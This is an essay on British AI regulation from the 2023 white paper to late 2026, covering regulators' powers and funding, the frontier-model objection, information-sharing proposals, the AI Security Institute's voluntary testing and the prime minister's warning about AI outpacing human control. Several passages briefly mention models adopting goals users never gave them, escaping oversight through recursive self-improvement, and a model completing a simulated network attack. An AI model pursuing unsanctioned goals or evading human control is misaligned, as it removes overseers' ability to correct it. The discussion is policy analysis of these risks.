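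Donelan's better argument was that a law would take about a year to pass in Britain, while companies would release their next models within six months and a government institute could already test them. This is a fair reason to begin testing without waiting for a law, but it has little to do with whether regulators of insurance or policing should have a duty to consider fairness. The government could have started testing and also introduced that duty. She also conceded that "eventually we will have to get to that point", which went further than the white paper's conditional promise.

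She admitted that the government had not done the gap analysis as formally as the committee wanted. Her most senior official, Sarah Munby, described it as a continuous conversation in which regulators sometimes decided they did not need something they had first thought they might. Munby argued that most regulators already had a legal basis for the outcomes they were supposed to secure and lacked only guidance. Her example was the ICO, which could already enforce fairness under data protection law. But the Ada Lovelace Institute had found that regulators in education could not even compel organisations to hand over information. Unless the government published its analysis, outsiders could not tell which case was more typical.

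### Ten million pounds and the final report

In their consultation response of 6 February 2024, ministers gave the committee part of what it had asked for. They promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits, which Clark welcomed in *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, and to set up a steering committee of officials and regulators. They also issued the first guidance on applying the principles and announced £10 million to build up regulators' expertise. But they did not introduce the due-regard duty, arguing that a non-statutory approach was easier to adapt while they were still developing it.

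Ministers also asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. In its plan, the ICO explained how it would use data protection law to make organisations identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Ministers had therefore shown that they could get plans from regulators by asking, but carrying out a plan is much harder than publishing one, particularly for a regulator short of money.

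In its final report, published on 28 May 2024, the committee judged the £10 million "clearly insufficient". Split equally, it would have given each of the 14 regulators about £714,000, or 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. The comparison with Microsoft does not show what a regulator needs. The committee had better evidence from Dame Melanie Dawes, who ran the communications regulator Ofcom. She said that the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget flat in cash terms for years, and that Ofcom would need new resources if ministers wanted it to do more on AI. Regulators had also told an official ethics body that tight budgets limited how quickly they could respond to AI.

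The committee asked the next government to give regulators more money and suggested a levy on industry. A levy might not have solved Ofcom's problem, because Ofcom already gets its income from the companies it regulates and still has to stay within the Treasury's cap.

The committee had become more cautious about legislation. It no longer called for a bill at once, and instead told the next government to "stand ready" to introduce one if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary promises proved inadequate. This was partly because MPs approved the report on 23 May, the day after Sunak called the election, when it was too late to pass a bill. But the committee also asked ministers for the kind of test that paragraph 12 lacked. They were to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether it had happened.

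Some recommendations were less cautious. The committee wanted developers to be required to report statistics on bias, much as employers report their gender pay gaps. The government probably could not have enforced this without legislation. The MPs also wanted the steering committee to be able to direct regulators with overlapping remits while respecting their independence, but did not explain how it could do both.

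The Labour government replied in January 2025. It agreed that Britain needed an AI law and promised to consult on one shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But it had in mind binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, not the duty on regulators. The law firm Burges Salmon counted 62 recommendations that the government had responded to.

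### Late 2025 and the European default

The committee thought a law was unlikely before late 2025, which proved too hopeful. By December 2026, Parliament had still not passed the kind of AI bill the committee wanted. The July 2024 election does not fully explain the delay, since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law less than a year after it, though that Act reused much of an earlier bill. A one-clause duty on regulators would presumably have been easier to draft, so its absence looks more like a choice.

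Ministers have since sought new powers of a different kind. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 they proposed adding to a cybersecurity bill to let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That month the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Breese described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

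The fear of a European default has so far come only partly true, because Europe has also been late. In 2023 the committee noted reports that the AI Act might not be fully in force until 2026. The EU published the Act in July 2024 but amended it in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline. Many of the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 and others from August 2028, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Rules requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on time, in August 2026.

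This gives some support to Donelan, who had warned against rushing to legislate. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were largely cosmetic and had only given Brussels more time. But the EU has also used the same revision to extend its restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an account published by the research project ALFIE. A British company that sells recruitment software in France will still have to meet the high-risk rules there from December 2027, whatever Parliament does, and may well find it cheaper to sell the same version at home. The committee treated this prospect as a danger to British influence, but it might be an improvement for British job applicants, who have no dedicated regulator for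 recruitment.

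## The objection that the most powerful models were left out

In its consultation response of February 2024, the UK government also used a hypothetical rejected job applicant to show where its scheme might fail. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, uses a recruitment tool made by another British company. The tool rejects a clearly suitable candidate, Ms Smith, who claims discrimination. An investigation traces the problem to a foundation model that a third company, based outside Britain, trained on biased employment records. The accountancy firm would probably be liable under equality law, though it did not build the model and cannot fix it, and the developer could continue supplying the same model to other customers.

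The white paper attached its principles to uses of AI, which works well if the organisation using a system can control the risk. Critics objected that users of the most capable models often cannot. A dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, may appear during training, before any sector has a product to regulate, and developers do not always know what a model can do until they test it. A thief might steal the model at that point, or the developer might publish it. It may later be used in hospitals, banks and schools at once, under several regulators. Guidance from the health regulator would also not stop a criminal from using the model to attack a hospital.

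### What the white paper did say

The white paper, published only two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, addressed foundation models in section 3.3.3. The UK government acknowledged there that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that their defects could spread quickly. Regulators could issue guidance to developers, and the central functions would monitor the models closely. Ministers also suggested tracking the computing power used in training, perhaps with a statutory duty to report models above a certain size.

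But ministers concluded that it would be "premature" to take specific regulatory action on foundation models, because this might stifle innovation and discourage people from adopting AI. They also worried about making developers too responsible for what other people did with their models. Ministers had therefore recognised most of the structural problem and one possible remedy, and the critics mainly disagreed with their decision to wait.

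The white paper gave much less space to catastrophic risks. On page 50, in a box about the central risk function, ministers gave two examples of "high impact but low probability" risks that the government would monitor. These were existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and AI's risk to biosecurity. They gave no figure for either probability. The two risks are quite different, because software that helps someone make a pathogen need not be nearly as capable as an AI that could threaten humanity by itself.

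An unlikely risk can still be a high priority, because expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a hypothetical disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, ten times that of a fault certain to kill 100. What a government should do also depends on how much harm a rule would prevent. A rule that halved the chance of the disaster would save an expected 500 lives a year. A rule that targeted the wrong models would cost money without saving anyone.

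A defender of the white paper could add that researchers did not agree on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do, so a law drafted in early 2023 might well have targeted the wrong thing. That is a good argument against detailed safety rules at the time. It is a weaker argument for relying on monitoring alone, because the white paper's feedback loop was meant to correct mistakes as evidence came in, and the first clear evidence of a catastrophic risk might not come until the catastrophe happened. It hardly counts against requiring developers to tell the government what they were building, which would have helped ministers learn about the models.

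### Who pressed the objection

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, put the objection to ministers directly. CLTR, in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, praised much of the white paper, including its recognition that foundation models might need different treatment, but warned that parts of it might soon be out of date. It sorted the dangers by where they arise:

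- in development, where a model might acquire dangerous abilities or adopt goals that its users never gave it
- in proliferation, where malicious people get hold of a model that has no safeguards
- in deployment, where careless use might cause a catastrophic accident or damage critical infrastructure
- in wider society, through effects such as lost jobs and weaker democracy

The white paper dealt best with deployment. CLTR asked for mandatory standards for everyone who builds, supplies or uses foundation models, and for preparations to regulate frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. It also wanted the central risk function to follow the "three lines of defence", a standard method that separates the people who manage a risk from those who oversee them and those who audit both. Finally, it proposed a voluntary scheme for AI companies to share information with the government.

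*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, sets out that scheme in detail. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published it on its blog as their view rather than its own. Leading companies would report to the Office for Artificial Intelligence before training a large model, then send fuller reports during training and before and after release. The reports would include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack and weapon design, and how much computing power the company was using, with what chips and where. Ideally the government would have a month's notice of both training and release.

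Mulani and Whittlestone thought one policy manager and two technical experts could run all this. Three companies had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone did not consider this a substitute. Officials cannot tell how much computing power went into a finished model by using it, and by the time it is finished they have lost months in which to prepare.

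The scheme would have been cheap, but a company could have left it or withheld an embarrassing result. The paper also noted that companies might stop looking for dangerous abilities if they had to report them. It suggested promises about how the government would use the information, and possibly some protection from liability. Such protection would have been awkward to combine with the Ada Lovelace Institute's wish to put liability on whichever company could best prevent the harm.

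The two centres' views are not fully independent. Jess Whittlestone worked at CLTR, and Janjeva and Mulani (2023) helped write a briefing that CLTR published that August with a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The briefing found that Britain was not resilient enough to AI risks, according to CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023), and again separated the risks of designing and training a model from those of using it. A harsher opinion piece in PoliticsHome accused ministers of "a complete failure to oversee AI development".

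Much of the alarm about AI that spring concerned the technology in general rather than the white paper. In May 2023, for example, researchers and developers signed a statement on extinction risk. The Commons committee later quoted evidence on human extinction from two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, but they gave it before the white paper was published, so it bears only on how serious the risk was.

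### The twelfth challenge

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed existential risk last among its twelve challenges and did not decide who was right about it. Ian Hogarth, an investor whom ministers had just chosen to chair their Foundation Model Taskforce, had written that "God-like AI" might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, who advised the government on AI, said in June 2023 that models might be able to "kill many humans, not all humans" within two years. Whittlestone and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, described the more specific risks of new biological or chemical weapons, unintended military escalation and weakened nuclear deterrence.

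Osborne thought the predictions of extinction could come true and saw the control of nuclear weapons as a model for preventing it. Cohen asked the committee to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed. If everyone understood this, he said, there would be no race to reach it. But people did not agree that the danger was real, and those who doubt it will keep racing. The committee also noted that inspections like those for nuclear weapons would be difficult diplomatically and technically.

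On the other side, Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, said that a focus on artificial general intelligence left no room for rational discussion of any other outcome. Meta had an interest in the debate because it was building large models, but she could be right that the focus crowds out other discussion even if the danger is real. Connected by Data, a campaign group with no such interest, similarly warned against "an overfocus on remote and extreme risks" in its reply to the white paper. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, was joking more than arguing when he suggested that if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is. The committee wrote that people should not view AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions".

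The Ada Lovelace Institute thought ministers could address both present and extreme harms, because both called for the same powers over developers. An official who can inspect a company's training data and test results can look for racial bias as well as for help with making weapons. This seems right for information and testing, but less clearly so for money and staff, since an expert who spends a month on bioweapon risks cannot spend that month on recruitment software.

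The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) reached a similar position, though it was more sceptical about the most extreme risks. In its February report on large language models, it judged that an AI catastrophe killing thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out, and that fears of human extinction were exaggerated. It still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, so the case for legal powers evidently does not depend on believing the most frightening predictions.

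One of the Lords committee's witnesses defended the white paper in evidence published by UK Parliament. The witness said that using a language model to write poetry carries different risks from using it to recommend medical treatment, and that existing regulators might be best placed to design any new rules. This is a fair answer for poetry and medicine, but it does not address people who steal a model or use it to commit crimes.

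### Testing by agreement

The government's emphasis changed faster than its regulatory plan. It had conceived the Foundation Model Taskforce partly as industrial policy, and the initial £100 million that ministers announced for it in April 2023 was for computing infrastructure and trials in public services. By the time they appointed Hogarth in June, the taskforce's job included research on AI safety. A legal research blog at the University of Bristol said the white paper might seem obsolete before its consultation closed.

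In March, ministers used a box on page 50 of the white paper to deal with risks such as the loss of human control over AI. Sunak told MPs in July that the government could probably do much of what was needed without legislation, at least at first, by getting access to the models and testing them. In September his deputy, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations that a British summit would address the risk of "losing control of the machines", according to The Independent's *Humans could lose control of AI machines*.

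The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Seven AI companies had published their safety policies before the summit at Donelan's request. Some of the countries and companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. In Britain, the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, took on this work. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

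The AI Safety Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, researches ways to make them safer and shares what it learns. The UK government has said that the institute is "not a regulator" and does not certify any model as safe. If it finds something alarming, it talks to the developer about safeguards and alerts other parts of government. It cannot keep a model off the market, as a medicines regulator can with a drug. It depends on companies for access, and they have some reason to cooperate because its testers may find faults that their own staff missed. This arrangement is most likely to fail when a test result would delay a valuable product.

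In their response to the consultation, ministers admitted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that the context-based approach might miss significant risks from highly capable general-purpose models and leave their developers unaccountable. They thought every country would eventually need a law. A British law would target the few companies building the most powerful models, identified by the computing power used in training and by tests of what the models could do. It might require better risk management or information about training data.

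This conceded most of the structural objection, less than a year after ministers had called action premature. But they would legislate only under several conditions:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and they had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risk
- they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risk
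- they were confident that a law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation and competition

Each condition is sensible, but ministers gave no measure or date for any of them. They had likewise not said how they would judge whether the due-regard duty was needed. They also listed ten sets of unanswered questions, including which risks to address and when it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

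### The promised bill

Labour seemed ready to legislate without further delay, but its King's Speech of July 2024 included only an intention to legislate on the most powerful models, not a bill. On 10 January 2025, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the reply in which the new government promised to consult on a law. In *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker expected the consultation that spring.

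The reply would have left the rest of the white paper's scheme largely unchanged. Ministers still thought existing regulators were best placed to apply rules to most uses of AI. They also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, which SCL reports was meant to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. A statute could make the institute permanent without requiring companies to give it access to their models. The Commons committee had asked which models the institute had been unable to examine, and the government answered that many details of its work with developers were commercially sensitive.

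Some supporters of more AI regulation did not think a frontier bill should come first. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that ministers could justify such a bill only alongside more money for existing regulators and a plan to close other known gaps in the law. This would have addressed more of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaints, but ministers would have had more to finish before they could pass anything.

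The consultation did not take place in spring 2025. In January 2026, a month after the technology minister had almost ruled out a general AI bill, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the promised rules had stalled, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The speaker said companies had to prepare for measures that might be heavy-handed without knowing what they would be. Nearly three years after the white paper promised businesses clarity, the government was creating uncertainty by neither passing a law nor clearly abandoning the idea. The King's Speech of 2026 did not resolve that uncertainty.

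### Burnham's warning

Andy Burnham became prime minister that July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). The models had changed a great deal since the white paper, in which ministers mentioned that language models could write software but worried mainly about their convincing mistakes. According to the campaign group PauseAI, the AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Although the attack was only simulated, the result makes it harder to treat dangerous abilities in general-purpose models as a distant possibility.

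In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties proportionate to risk, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter. The white paper had also relied on existing regulators, and this approach still left open who would regulate the developers.

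Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up mostly of the chairs of other Commons committees, that AI might be approaching a "tipping point". The danger was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. In 2023 the Commons committee had told readers not to think of AI as capable of self-improvement.

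The House of Lords Library describes both an active form of loss of control and a passive one, in which people stop properly overseeing AI systems. Burnham also had a more immediate worry, saying that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

He proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will reach at its November 2027 summit. Under these principles, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. The fourth principle is that AI should serve the public good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, adds that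 Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and that the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier models and cyber defence.

The disclosure principle resembles what Mulani and Whittlestone proposed in 2023, and it is still voluntary. At the hearing, Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reasons to withhold such details, including security, but under a voluntary system it largely decides what the public can see.

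In October, ministers proposed a power to inspect AI companies and test their systems, which would change this if Parliament passes it. Burnham acknowledged that the cybersecurity bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. He wants an international agreement before a dedicated law, but accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the 2027 summit. For now, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, which they can decline.
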